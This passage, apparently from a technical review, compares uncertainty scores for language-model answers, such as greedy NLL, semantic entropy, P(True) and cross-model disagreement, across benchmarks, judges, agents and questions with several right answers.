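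The result also depends on the dataset. On TriviaQA, G-NLL averaged 0.725 and count-based semantic entropy 0.692. On Natural Questions the two were nearly equal, at 0.669 and 0.671, and at least one sampling-based score beat G-NLL in 11 of the 18 settings. G-NLL's average lead is only 0.014, but it also takes less computation than the sampling-based scores.

### Why the two results are compatible

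Like Kuhn and colleagues, Aichberger and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than sequence entropy. The likelihood-weighted version of semantic entropy averaged 0.690 and the count-based version 0.707, compared with 0.677 for sequence entropy. They also tested a score that Kuhn and colleagues had not.

G-NLL has an advantage in this test because the researchers graded the greedy answer. When that answer has a probability of 0.5, semantic entropy is much higher if 20 competing answers share the other half than if a single one has it, as in the earlier Canberra example. But if the model is calibrated, the greedy answer is right half the time in both cases. G-NLL ignores how the remaining probability is divided, which doesn't affect whether the greedy answer is right.

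The scored string also has to be the answer the user sees. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, the greedy answer is Canberra, with an NLL of 0.51 nats. Someone who scored a random sample would draw Sydney 40% of the time and attach its NLL of 0.92 to the Canberra answer. On TriviaQA, Aichberger and colleagues found that the NLL of a sampled answer was clearly worse at predicting wrong answers than the NLL of the greedy one. Beam search, which finds more probable strings, did only slightly better than greedy decoding.

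Short answers help because they leave less room for alternative wordings. Every score in the table did worse on full sentences, although a change of judge accounts for much of the drop from the word-overlap column. Dividing by length cut G-NLL's average AUROC from 0.617 to 0.547 on full sentences, but by only about 0.01 on short answers. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to near-certain tokens diluting the score.

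If a model is calibrated over meanings, the best score for this task is the total probability of all outputs that share the answer's meaning, because that is the chance that the answer is right. Aichberger and colleagues derive such a measure, the maximum cluster probability, from the same zero-one loss. They left testing it to future work, noting that it needs several samples and so saves no computation over semantic entropy.

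### Longer answers, images and sound

The simplest estimate of that probability from sampled answers is the share of samples that agree. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested this answer frequency on 685,000 long responses to science and maths questions. It used up to 20 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Answer frequency was the best calibrated of the methods tested. The confidence that models stated in words was biased and had little relation to correctness.

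They also measured the probabilities of option letters in multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning often moved nearly all the probability to one letter, an effect they call polarisation. Strong polarisation amounts to saturation, which makes the probabilities less useful for ranking answers. Reasoning before answering seemed to reduce polarisation in some companies' models. The study concerns calibration, which requires scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't compare raw NLL with semantic entropy.

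LM-Polygraph, an open-source benchmark that Fadeeva and colleagues released in 2023, accepts unbounded scores. It included sequence probability as a baseline before G-NLL had a theoretical justification. Later reports from the project rank methods by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. A ratio of 0 matches random rejection, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Müller and colleagues object to relying on a single number and point out that this work does not address calibration.

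The clearest evidence on length comes from models that answer questions about images. Seifi and colleagues compared token-level, semantic and self-assessed uncertainty across twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives computing requirements as multiples of what answering alone requires. The token entropies come from a second run at a temperature of 1.

| Score | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
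|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Token entropy was almost as good as the best method on short answers and little better than chance on long ones. Semantic methods had little disagreement to measure among multiple-choice answers, which formed only 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average, compared with more than five for free-form answers. Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) did best on single sentences because each of those questions depended on one fact, which the model could judge as a whole.

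Other methods sometimes beat sampling on long answers too. In models with 26 billion parameters or more, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy, which uses sampling. Seifi and colleagues therefore built a rule that uses token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones. Its average AUROC of 0.74 matched that of kernel language entropy, but it needed only twice the compute of answering alone, while kernel language entropy needed 11 times.

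Even with the better scores, a system would have to withhold many usable answers. With at most 20% of released answers allowed to be wrong, the models could answer 36% of the long-answer questions using P(True), 33% using kernel language entropy, and 9% using the highest token entropy. The models were right 56% of the time, so a perfect ranking would have let them answer about 70%. The long-answer results rest on only 278 questions, and the single-sentence results on 200.

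Results for audio models are similar but leave the main comparison open. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) tested three models on questions about speech, music and other sounds. Each model answered at a temperature of 0.1, then generated ten more samples at a temperature of 1 to measure uncertainty. On four benchmarks of general understanding and reasoning, semantic entropy and P(True) generally predicted wrong answers better than sequence entropy, with or without length normalisation.

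That advantage was less stable on questions about sounds absent from the recording and on questions the recording could not answer, where the best score varied with the model and benchmark. The study supports Kuhn and colleagues' result but does not contradict G-NLL's, because it did not test the NLL of the low-temperature answer.

### Routing and agents

A system that passes difficult questions to a larger model needs a score that predicts the smaller model's errors. Pishehvar and colleagues tested such scores on 250 GSM8K word problems, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for mean NLL. In a second sample of 150 problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.863.

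The gap is large, but the design favoured semantic entropy in two ways. The software extracted the final number before clustering, while the mean NLL covered the whole reply, including the working. The software also marked the answer from the largest cluster, so the size of that cluster directly measured support for the answer. Using a greedy answer and its sequence NLL would have matched the G-NLL experiments more closely.

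Pishehvar and colleagues added a control that most studies lack, a score based only on the difficulty of the question. For GSM8K, they estimated the number of steps in each problem by counting the calculation lines in the reference solution, which a deployed system would not have. This count had an AUROC of 0.649, and mean NLL did no better. Semantic entropy did much better than both.

On synthetic arithmetic, semantic entropy scored a seemingly strong 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but the same control did about as well. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830, and that product can be calculated from the question without running a model.

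Finding errors is easier than choosing which questions to send to a larger model, because the larger model may fail too. For predicting which questions only the larger model got right, semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.734, while mean NLL's stayed at 0.648. Sending the 56% of questions with the highest semantic entropy to the larger model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for sending the same number at random. This was also higher than the 48.4% from sending every question, because the smaller model was sometimes right where the larger one was wrong.

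Sampling to decide when to call the larger model can cost more than always calling it. If an answer costs 1 unit from the smaller model and 12 from the larger, ten small-model samples plus a 56% chance of a large-model call cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always using the larger model. In a separate test, semantic entropy detected errors just as well with five samples (AUROC 0.865) as with ten (0.862), but less well with three (0.791). With five samples, some routing rules cost less than 12 units per question and matched or beat the larger model's accuracy.

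Which score works better also depends on the type of question. Pishehvar and colleagues describe work by Soiffer and colleagues, who used agreement among several small models to decide when to call a larger one. Agreement worked less well on short factual questions answered from memory, and token-level confidence outperformed it there. This fits G-NLL's good results on short answers.

Agents add another complication because they may search, read and reason before they answer. In their study of LProp, Shi and colleagues had agents answer 1,024 questions in each of three settings, with up to six steps per question. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, and StrategyQA questions require a yes-or-no answer based on unstated reasoning steps. The researchers applied all the scores to the same greedy answers, so differences in AUROC reflect the scores alone.

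| Score | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence NLL | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mean NLL | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Shi and colleagues' trained estimator | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Semantic entropy beat sequence NLL in every setting, by 0.03 to 0.06. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, after rejecting the 30% of answers with the highest semantic entropy, 80.6% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75.3% for sequence NLL. Semantic entropy required ten more complete runs of the agent, or up to 60 extra steps, per question. The estimator trained on 512 questions with marked answers did better still.

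### How marking answers can change the winner

AUROC depends on how answers are judged to be correct. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, G-NLL's average AUROC on short answers was 0.826 using word overlap to judge correctness and 0.719 using a language model, with the same answers and scores. That difference of 0.107 is larger than G-NLL's lead over count-based semantic entropy on those answers, which was 0.019 with word overlap and 0.010 with the language model.

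Judges can also disagree. Aichberger and colleagues rejected the fifth of answers with the highest G-NLL and reported what share of the rest were right. For full sentences from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, that share was 71.5% according to one model judge and 85.1% according to an instruction-tuned judge, so on average the two must have disagreed about at least 13.6% of the remaining answers. G-NLL's clearest loss, by 0.038, was on these sentences.

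Some marking errors favour particular scores. The effect can be very large when the score and the judge are both biased by answer length, a problem Santilli and colleagues studied. Suppose half of a model's answers are single words and half are full sentences, and 80% of each are right. A score that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If a word-overlap judge marks every full sentence wrong, the score's measured AUROC rises to 0.92.

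Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, checked how often researchers guard against this. Of 67 relevant papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics since 2020, 61 used automated judges, and only 14 of those compared the judges with human markers. Ilia and Aziz then had people mark four models' greedy answers to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. This gave 12 combinations of model and question type, with about 100 answers each.

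Researchers calculated seven uncertainty scores and compared their AUROCs under human marking with those under automated judges. Poor judges tended to lower the AUROCs of the best scores and raise those of the worst. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, sequence entropy had the lowest AUROC of the seven under human marking, at 0.67. Poor judges raised it by an average of 0.29, usually moving sequence entropy to first or second place. With the same judges, the AUROC of the score that did best under human marking fell from 0.82 to 0.71, placing it about sixth.

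Even judges that usually agreed with people could distort the results. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, these judges lowered the AUROC of the best score from 0.92 to 0.81 on average. Judges with similar overall accuracy also ranked the scores differently because they misjudged different answers.

The effect of a single grading mistake on AUROC depends on which answer the judge misgrades. Suppose a score ranks five right answers as more certain than five wrong ones, for an AUROC of 1. If the judge mistakenly marks the least certain right answer as wrong, the AUROC is still 1. If it instead marks the most certain right answer as wrong, four of the 24 pairs of accepted and rejected answers are in the wrong order, and the AUROC drops to 0.83.

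The human marking is also a fairer test of the scores. Sequence entropy came last in nine of the 12 combinations. P(True) and the model's stated confidence each came first in three, as did the probability of the single greedy answer, with or without length normalisation. Semantic entropy never came first, but a related score, the share of samples that do not contradict the answer, also came first in three. With only 100 answers per combination, small differences could be due to chance, but sequence entropy's poor results agree with the G-NLL experiments.

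Stated confidence did well here but badly in Müller and colleagues' study, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the task. Choosing a score based on someone else's benchmark is therefore risky. Ilia and Aziz recommend marking a modest number of answers by hand and checking that the automated judge produces the same ranking of uncertainty scores as the human marks, since high agreement on individual answers does not guarantee this.

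### Which errors each score catches

*DECK* (2026) sorts wrong answers by token-level confidence and agreement between samples to show whether two scores miss the same errors, which an AUROC doesn't show. It is named after the resulting four types of error. The last column lists the methods that should be able to detect each type. "Judge" means another language model that assesses the answer.

| Type | Token confidence | Agreement between samples | Methods that should detect it |
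|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | High | Low | Sampling, judge |
| Entrenched | High | High | Judge from a different provider |
| Confabulation | Low | Low | Token probabilities, sampling, judge |
| Knotted | Low | High | Token probabilities, judge |

The taxonomy explains how two scores can have similar AUROCs and still be worth combining. If a model's errors are mostly confabulations, either score will catch them, so token probabilities are enough and take less compute. If many are Drift errors, sampling catches mistakes that token probabilities miss. Token probabilities are needed when many errors are Knotted, because the model's samples agree on the wrong answer.

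Whether samples can disagree despite a confident token score depends on how one measures confidence. If the whole answer has a high probability, samples taken at the same temperature can't disagree widely. They can still disagree when the token score is averaged over a long reply, comes from a lower temperature than the samples, or covers only a final answer that follows a chain of reasoning. Such disagreement is likely on GSM8K, which would fit the large gap there between semantic entropy and mean NLL.

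The Knotted type is harder to use in practice because an NLL threshold that flags these errors also flags right answers that can be worded in many ways, as in the Hamlet example.

Token probabilities are more useful when the samples agree partly by luck. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.8 will appear in every sample about 11% of the time with ten samples, and 51% of the time with three. Semantic entropy computed from those samples is then zero, just as it would be for an answer with a probability of 0.99. The NLLs of the two answers still differ, at 0.22 and 0.01 nats.

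Combining scores should therefore help most when there are few samples, and Pishehvar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With three samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.630 for finding questions that only the larger model could answer, mean NLL had 0.658, and the two together had 0.671. The benefit shrank with more samples. For finding the small model's errors with ten samples, adding mean NLL to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.852, because mean NLL was the weaker score and mostly added noise.

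*The DECK Taxonomy*, a related paper that tests the scheme on three models and four datasets, turns it into a procedure. Developers mark a small set of answers, check whether each type of score catches errors that the others miss, and weight the scores according to the mix of errors they find. Many teams use only a judge, and they could use this check to learn whether sampling or token probabilities would catch errors the judge misses. After deployment, developers can repeat the sorting to see whether the mix has changed, without marking more answers.

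The weights have to be set for the model and questions in use, since the right weights may be quite different for a reasoning model and a model that answers in one word. Combining scores is unlikely to rank answers well on questions that call for knowledge the models lack. On those questions, *The DECK Taxonomy* reports that token probabilities, agreement between samples and judges all fell to nearly random AUROCs, so it recommends detecting such questions and having the system abstain.

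## Questions with several right answers, and errors repeated in every sample

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording, but both it and token probabilities are misleading on two kinds of question. Some questions have several right answers, so a model that can give all of them may vary its answer and seem uncertain. On other questions, the model repeats one wrong answer in nearly every sample and seems certain. The DECK taxonomy calls these errors Entrenched.

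One-word answers show both problems clearly, because wording then plays no part. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores are in nats.

| Question | Model's answers | Semantic entropy | NLL of the most probable answer | Chance that a sampled answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of the four Beatles. | John, Paul, George, Ringo (0.25 each) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0% |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth (0.25 each) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 75% |
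| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney (0.98), Canberra (0.02) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 98% |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris (0.98), Lyon (0.02) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2% |

The first two rows have identical scores, and so do the last two. A system that sent every answer above 1 nat for human review would flag all the correct Beatles answers and accept the wrong answer "Sydney". Sampling would not help, because there is an 82% chance that ten samples from the third row would all be "Sydney", which would make the estimated semantic entropy zero.

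### What entropy guarantees when there is one right answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) works out when entropy is informative about error. It defines a model's error on a question as the KL divergence from the true distribution over answers to the model's distribution. If the true distribution gives each Beatle equal probability, the error in the first row is zero. In the second row it is 1.39 nats, because only Canberra is right.

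When a question has one right answer, this error is the NLL of that answer's meaning. High entropy then guarantees some error. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.61 nats, neither can have a probability above 0.7, so the right one has an NLL of at least 0.36.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is overall:

share of low-entropy questions where the top answer is right ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × P]

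Here L is the average NLL of the right answer over all questions, P is the share of questions with low entropy, and γ is the smallest probability the top answer can have when entropy is low. If "low" means below 0.20 nats, γ is about 0.95. A model with an average NLL of 0.3 and low entropy on 80% of questions must be right on at least 87% of those low-entropy questions. With an average NLL of 1, the guaranteed minimum drops to 58%. Any model can therefore repeat an error in every sample, but a model with a low average NLL cannot do so on many questions.

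Both guarantees no longer hold if a question may have several right answers. For any distribution a model produces, the true distribution over answers might match it exactly, or might put all its probability on the answer the model rated least likely. No formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish these two cases. The proof concerns the worst case, so such a score could still be useful on typical questions.

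Entropy is hard to interpret when we don't know how many right answers a question has. If every question had several equally good answers, entropy would also be informative, but low entropy would be a bad sign instead of a good one, because it would show that the model had missed some of them.

Comparing models has the same weakness. If four models each always name a different Beatle, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average prediction exactly matches the true distribution.

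### Estimating the true distribution from Wikipedia

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed to know how probable each right answer should be. They took questions from AmbigQA and from the set of multiple-answer questions introduced in *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), and had a language model rewrite them to ask for one answer. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the answers. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact.

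Each answer's probability is its share of the passages found for that question. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Questions were dropped if any of their answers had no passages, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

They then compared several uncertainty scores with the measured error, using three base models and three post-trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where questions have one right answer. The table averages their results over the six models. The measure is a version of AUROC for errors that vary by degree, and 0.5 still means chance performance.

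| Score | TriviaQA | From MAQA | From AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (30 samples) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the best string found by beam search | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The score in the second row is closely related to G-NLL. Its performance fell less than that of semantic entropy, but only because it started lower. All the scores performed worse as the true entropy of the questions rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many of them tended to assign more uncertainty to correct answers than to wrong ones.

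The problem was worse for larger models. On the MAQA questions, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.69 for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 for one with 27 billion, while on TriviaQA it improved from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the answers and their guesses vary widely, so their high entropy does indicate ignorance.

The estimated distributions are fairly stable, since counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and nearly the same results for the scores. It is less clear that these distributions are the right target, because they describe how often Wikipedia states each fact. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

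A model can be right without matching these frequencies. One that always answers "Elsa" never makes a mistake, but this measure gives it an error of about 0.9 nats for leaving out Anna. That figure depends on the method's convention of assigning a probability of 0.01 to right answers that never appear in the samples. With 0.001, the error would be about 1.6 nats.

This affects post-trained models most, because their entropy was close to zero on most questions. The near-random results show that the scores do not track how well a model's answers match the frequencies in a body of text, but the scores may still detect wrong answers.

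### Smaller drops when the test is right or wrong

Studies that mark answers as right or wrong find a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues wrote 2,042 questions with several answers each, covering general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and asked models to list every answer. On the general-knowledge questions, the entropy at the first token of each answer had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 on similar questions with one answer. The AUROC for agreement between five sampled replies differed less, at 0.79 compared with 0.81.

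The token probabilities show why entropy became somewhat less useful. When a question had more right answers, the most probable one had a lower probability, but the total probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same. The model was dividing a similar amount of probability among more right answers.

Asking for a full list also makes agreement a better test. A model that can name all four Beatles should list the same four every time, but if asked for only one, it may give a different name in each sample. The good results for agreement therefore do not contradict those of Tomov and colleagues, who asked for one answer.

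Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, come closer to a direct comparison. They used GPT-5 to write three versions of each of 539 questions from MAQA, and people checked the results. One version has a single right answer, another asks for any one of several, and a third leaves out information needed to answer. The versions cover the same subjects and produced replies of similar length.

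This table gives prediction rejection ratios (higher is better) for the first two versions. All three models are post-trained.

| Model | Sequence NLL, one right answer | Sequence NLL, several | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.605 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.533 | 0.530 |

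Only Gemma shows a clear drop. Goloburda and colleagues still conclude that the scores get worse when a question has several right answers, partly because the rank correlation between score and correctness fell for all three models. But this correlation also shrinks when models make fewer mistakes, even if the AUROC stays the same, and all three made fewer mistakes on these questions. For sequence NLL, the lower error rate alone would reduce Llama's correlation from 0.48 to about 0.44 and Qwen's from 0.45 to 0.43. The measured value was 0.43 for both, so only Gemma's correlation fell much further than the lower error rate explains.

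One likely reason for the small effect is that post-trained models tend to give the same answer repeatedly, even when others are also correct. Their scores then stay low on questions with several right answers, as long as the repeated answer is one of them.

On the third version of the questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer at most 3.5% of the time, and otherwise picked an interpretation and answered. Goloburda and colleagues counted all such answers as wrong and mixed these questions with the single-answer versions. For Qwen, asking the model to state its confidence gave a ratio of 0.56 on this mixture, compared with 0.39 for both sequence NLL and semantic entropy. A model that settles on one reading of a vague question can give the same answer every time, so both sequence NLL and semantic entropy can be low even when the answer is counted as wrong.

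### Judging the samples, or labelling the questions

If variety is not a sign of error, one alternative is to check the varied answers. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example "What is a date?", which a model could correctly answer with a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. Their score, PROBAR, is the share of sampled answers that a judge, usually another language model, considers adequate:

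PROBAR = (number of adequate samples) / (number of samples)

With a perfect judge, this would distinguish all four rows of the first table. Every answer naming a Beatle would pass, as would about a quarter of the answers in the second row, and "Sydney" would fail each time. But the judge has to supply knowledge that the model's probabilities don't contain, so the score can be no more accurate than the judge.

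Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR with ten samples from OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. It generally predicted errors better than semantic entropy, both on questions about a passage and on predicting the next word of a text. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, it did better for all but one model. They then grouped the answers to 50 ambiguous questions by hand. PROBAR with an automated judge still did better than semantic entropy using the hand-made groups, so better clustering would not have closed the gap.

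Some of PROBAR's advantage may come from its judge being a stronger model. The judge for the passage questions was a 2024 model, whereas the OPT models date from 2022. The judge could also read the passage, which makes judging much easier than it is for questions answered from memory.

Another approach is to interpret the same score differently for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for each kind of question. A classifier estimated how likely a question was to be ambiguous, and the system weighted the two networks' predictions accordingly. They also tried using the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of the classifier.

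The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B. "All six" combines the uncertainty scores they tested, and iterative prompting is a method described below.

| Scores used | Questions | No ambiguity information | Dataset labels | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Highest sequence probability | AmbigQA | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 |
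| Highest sequence probability | TriviaQA | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Iterative prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

The classifier usually helped more than the labels it was trained to predict, which is odd, especially since it was not very accurate (its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The classifier's output may also have reflected other evidence of error, because they describe predicting ambiguity from cluster statistics and the model's hidden states, both of which could also help predict mistakes.

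The row for iterative prompting supports the second explanation, because the dataset labels did not improve its ratio and the classifier nearly tripled it. The column with dataset labels therefore better shows how much knowing about ambiguity helps. Knowing about ambiguity adds 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy and at most 0.02 when all six scores are available.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

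Labels and judges both bring in outside information. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) introduced iterative prompting as an attempt to do without it. The method puts one possible answer into the prompt, asks the question again, and measures how much the new answer depends on the one in the prompt. The idea is that if the model has learned the subject, the added answer should not change its response.

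Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If it still gives each 0.5 after seeing either one in the prompt, its first and second answers are independent and their mutual information is zero. Under the method, this indicates that both answers are right. If the model instead repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats, which under the method indicates that the model doesn't know the answer.

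Iterative prompting assumes that false information in a prompt won't sway a model that would otherwise answer correctly. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In their tests, the method averaged 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on the questions from MAQA and 0.61 on those from AmbigQA, almost the same as semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues got much worse results, with a rejection ratio of 0.20 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on AmbigQA. The studies used different measures and models, but such a wide gap on TriviaQA suggests that implementation details matter a great deal.

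Iterative prompting can't detect repeated errors either. The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the model's first answer, which is only 0.10 nats in the Sydney example.

Hou and colleagues (2024) change the question instead. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, and the model under test answers each one several times. The usual decomposition then applies to clarifications instead of models:

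entropy of all answers = average entropy within each clarification + mutual information between answer and clarification

The labels are reversed here, so disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric, because it comes from the question, and uncertainty that remains within a clarification counts as epistemic. For "What is the capital of Georgia?", the clarified versions would ask about the US state and the country. If the model always answers "Atlanta" to one and "Tbilisi" to the other, the total of 0.69 nats is all aleatoric. If the model is instead unsure of a date, such as that of Waterloo, clarifying the question doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the 0.69 nats are all epistemic.

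The Beatles question needs no clarification, so this method counts all 1.39 nats as ignorance, even though the model can produce every correct answer. Yang and colleagues built MAQA partly because earlier work on separating the two kinds of uncertainty had relied on ambiguous questions that a clarification could settle.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but replace the clusters with degrees of similarity between answers. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, embeds each answer and computes von Neumann entropy, which kernel language entropy also uses. It computes this entropy for all the answers together and for the answers to each clarification. The average entropy across clarifications is the epistemic part, and the rest of the total is the aleatoric part.

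If "Atlanta" and "Tbilisi" have a similarity of 0.5, the Georgia question gets 0.56 nats of aleatoric uncertainty instead of 0.69. Accounting for partial similarity helps when answers differ only slightly, but it makes the result depend on the embeddings. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers. At that similarity, the Georgia question would get only 0.18 nats and could be mistaken for an unambiguous question.

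Walha and colleagues report that Spectral Uncertainty beat earlier methods at detecting ambiguous questions and predicting wrong answers. They claim this improvement for aleatoric and total uncertainty, but not for epistemic uncertainty alone. The method also has the same two limitations as its predecessor. It still scores the Beatles question as if the model didn't know the answer, and it still assigns near-zero total uncertainty when a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" every time.

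### Asking other models

A repeated error is invisible in one model's samples, but other models may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of similar-sized models from other companies. Their method needs only the text of the answers and a measure of similarity between 0 and 1:

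AU = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

EU = TU − AU

AU, TU and EU stand for aleatoric, total and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one model always answers "Sydney". Of four other models, three always answer "Canberra" and one always answers "Sydney". With a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, AU is 0 and both TU and EU are 0.75. If all four also answered "Sydney", all three scores would be 0 and the error would go undetected.

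Hamidieh and colleagues describe TU as the sum of the other two terms, but adding them cancels out the agreement among the model's own answers. TU therefore measures only how much those answers differ from other models' answers.

They tested five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. TU used two answers from each of the five models and AU used ten answers from one model, so each used ten answers in total. TU had the higher average AUROC on every task, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and German-to-English translation (0.13). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

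Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the method was most needed, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones. Earlier methods would have missed these errors because they compared models only when a model's own samples disagreed.

Some of the benefit may come from the comparison model's greater knowledge. On TriviaQA, the improvement was larger with a bigger, more capable comparison model, although a model less than half the size of the one under test still helped.

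The gains were smaller on tasks where right answers can take many forms, because comparing models helps with repeated errors but not with questions that have several right answers. If one model always says "Ringo" and the others divide their answers evenly among the four Beatles, its EU is 0.75, the same as in the Sydney example, even though all four answers are right. On AmbigQA, 53.2% of the remaining answers were right after the 20% with the highest EU were rejected, compared with 59.5% using AU and 60.2% using TU. Tomov and colleagues similarly found that disagreement among three models was their best score on TriviaQA but close to chance on the questions from MAQA.

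### Consistency and correctness

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning argues that these methods measure a model's internal consistency, not whether it is correct. The first table supports this, since a model can be equally consistent about Paris and Sydney. The objection also applies to token NLL.

Consistency still predicts correctness on many tasks. Semantic entropy averaged 0.82 on TriviaQA in Tomov and colleagues' tests, and agreement between samples did nearly as well in Yang and colleagues' study of general knowledge. One reason to expect this is that a low average NLL limits how often a model can be consistently wrong when each question has one right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models answering directly are right about as often as their samples agree.

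The objection and the reply can both be true, because the scores measure how consistent a model's answers are, and consistent answers are usually more accurate. This correlation depends on the model's training and the kind of question, and can fail when either changes. For example, preference training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

An uncertainty score can also have a good AUROC and still miss many repeated errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its samples agree on 80 of them, where 72 answers are right and 8 wrong, and disagree on the other 20, where 6 are right and 14 wrong. A score that records only whether the samples agree has an AUROC of 0.78, which would be respectable in most of these studies. Yet 8 of the 22 errors have the same score as 72 of the right answers, so no threshold can separate them. Finding those 8 takes evidence from outside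 the model, such as another model's answer, a judge that knows the subject or a document to check against.
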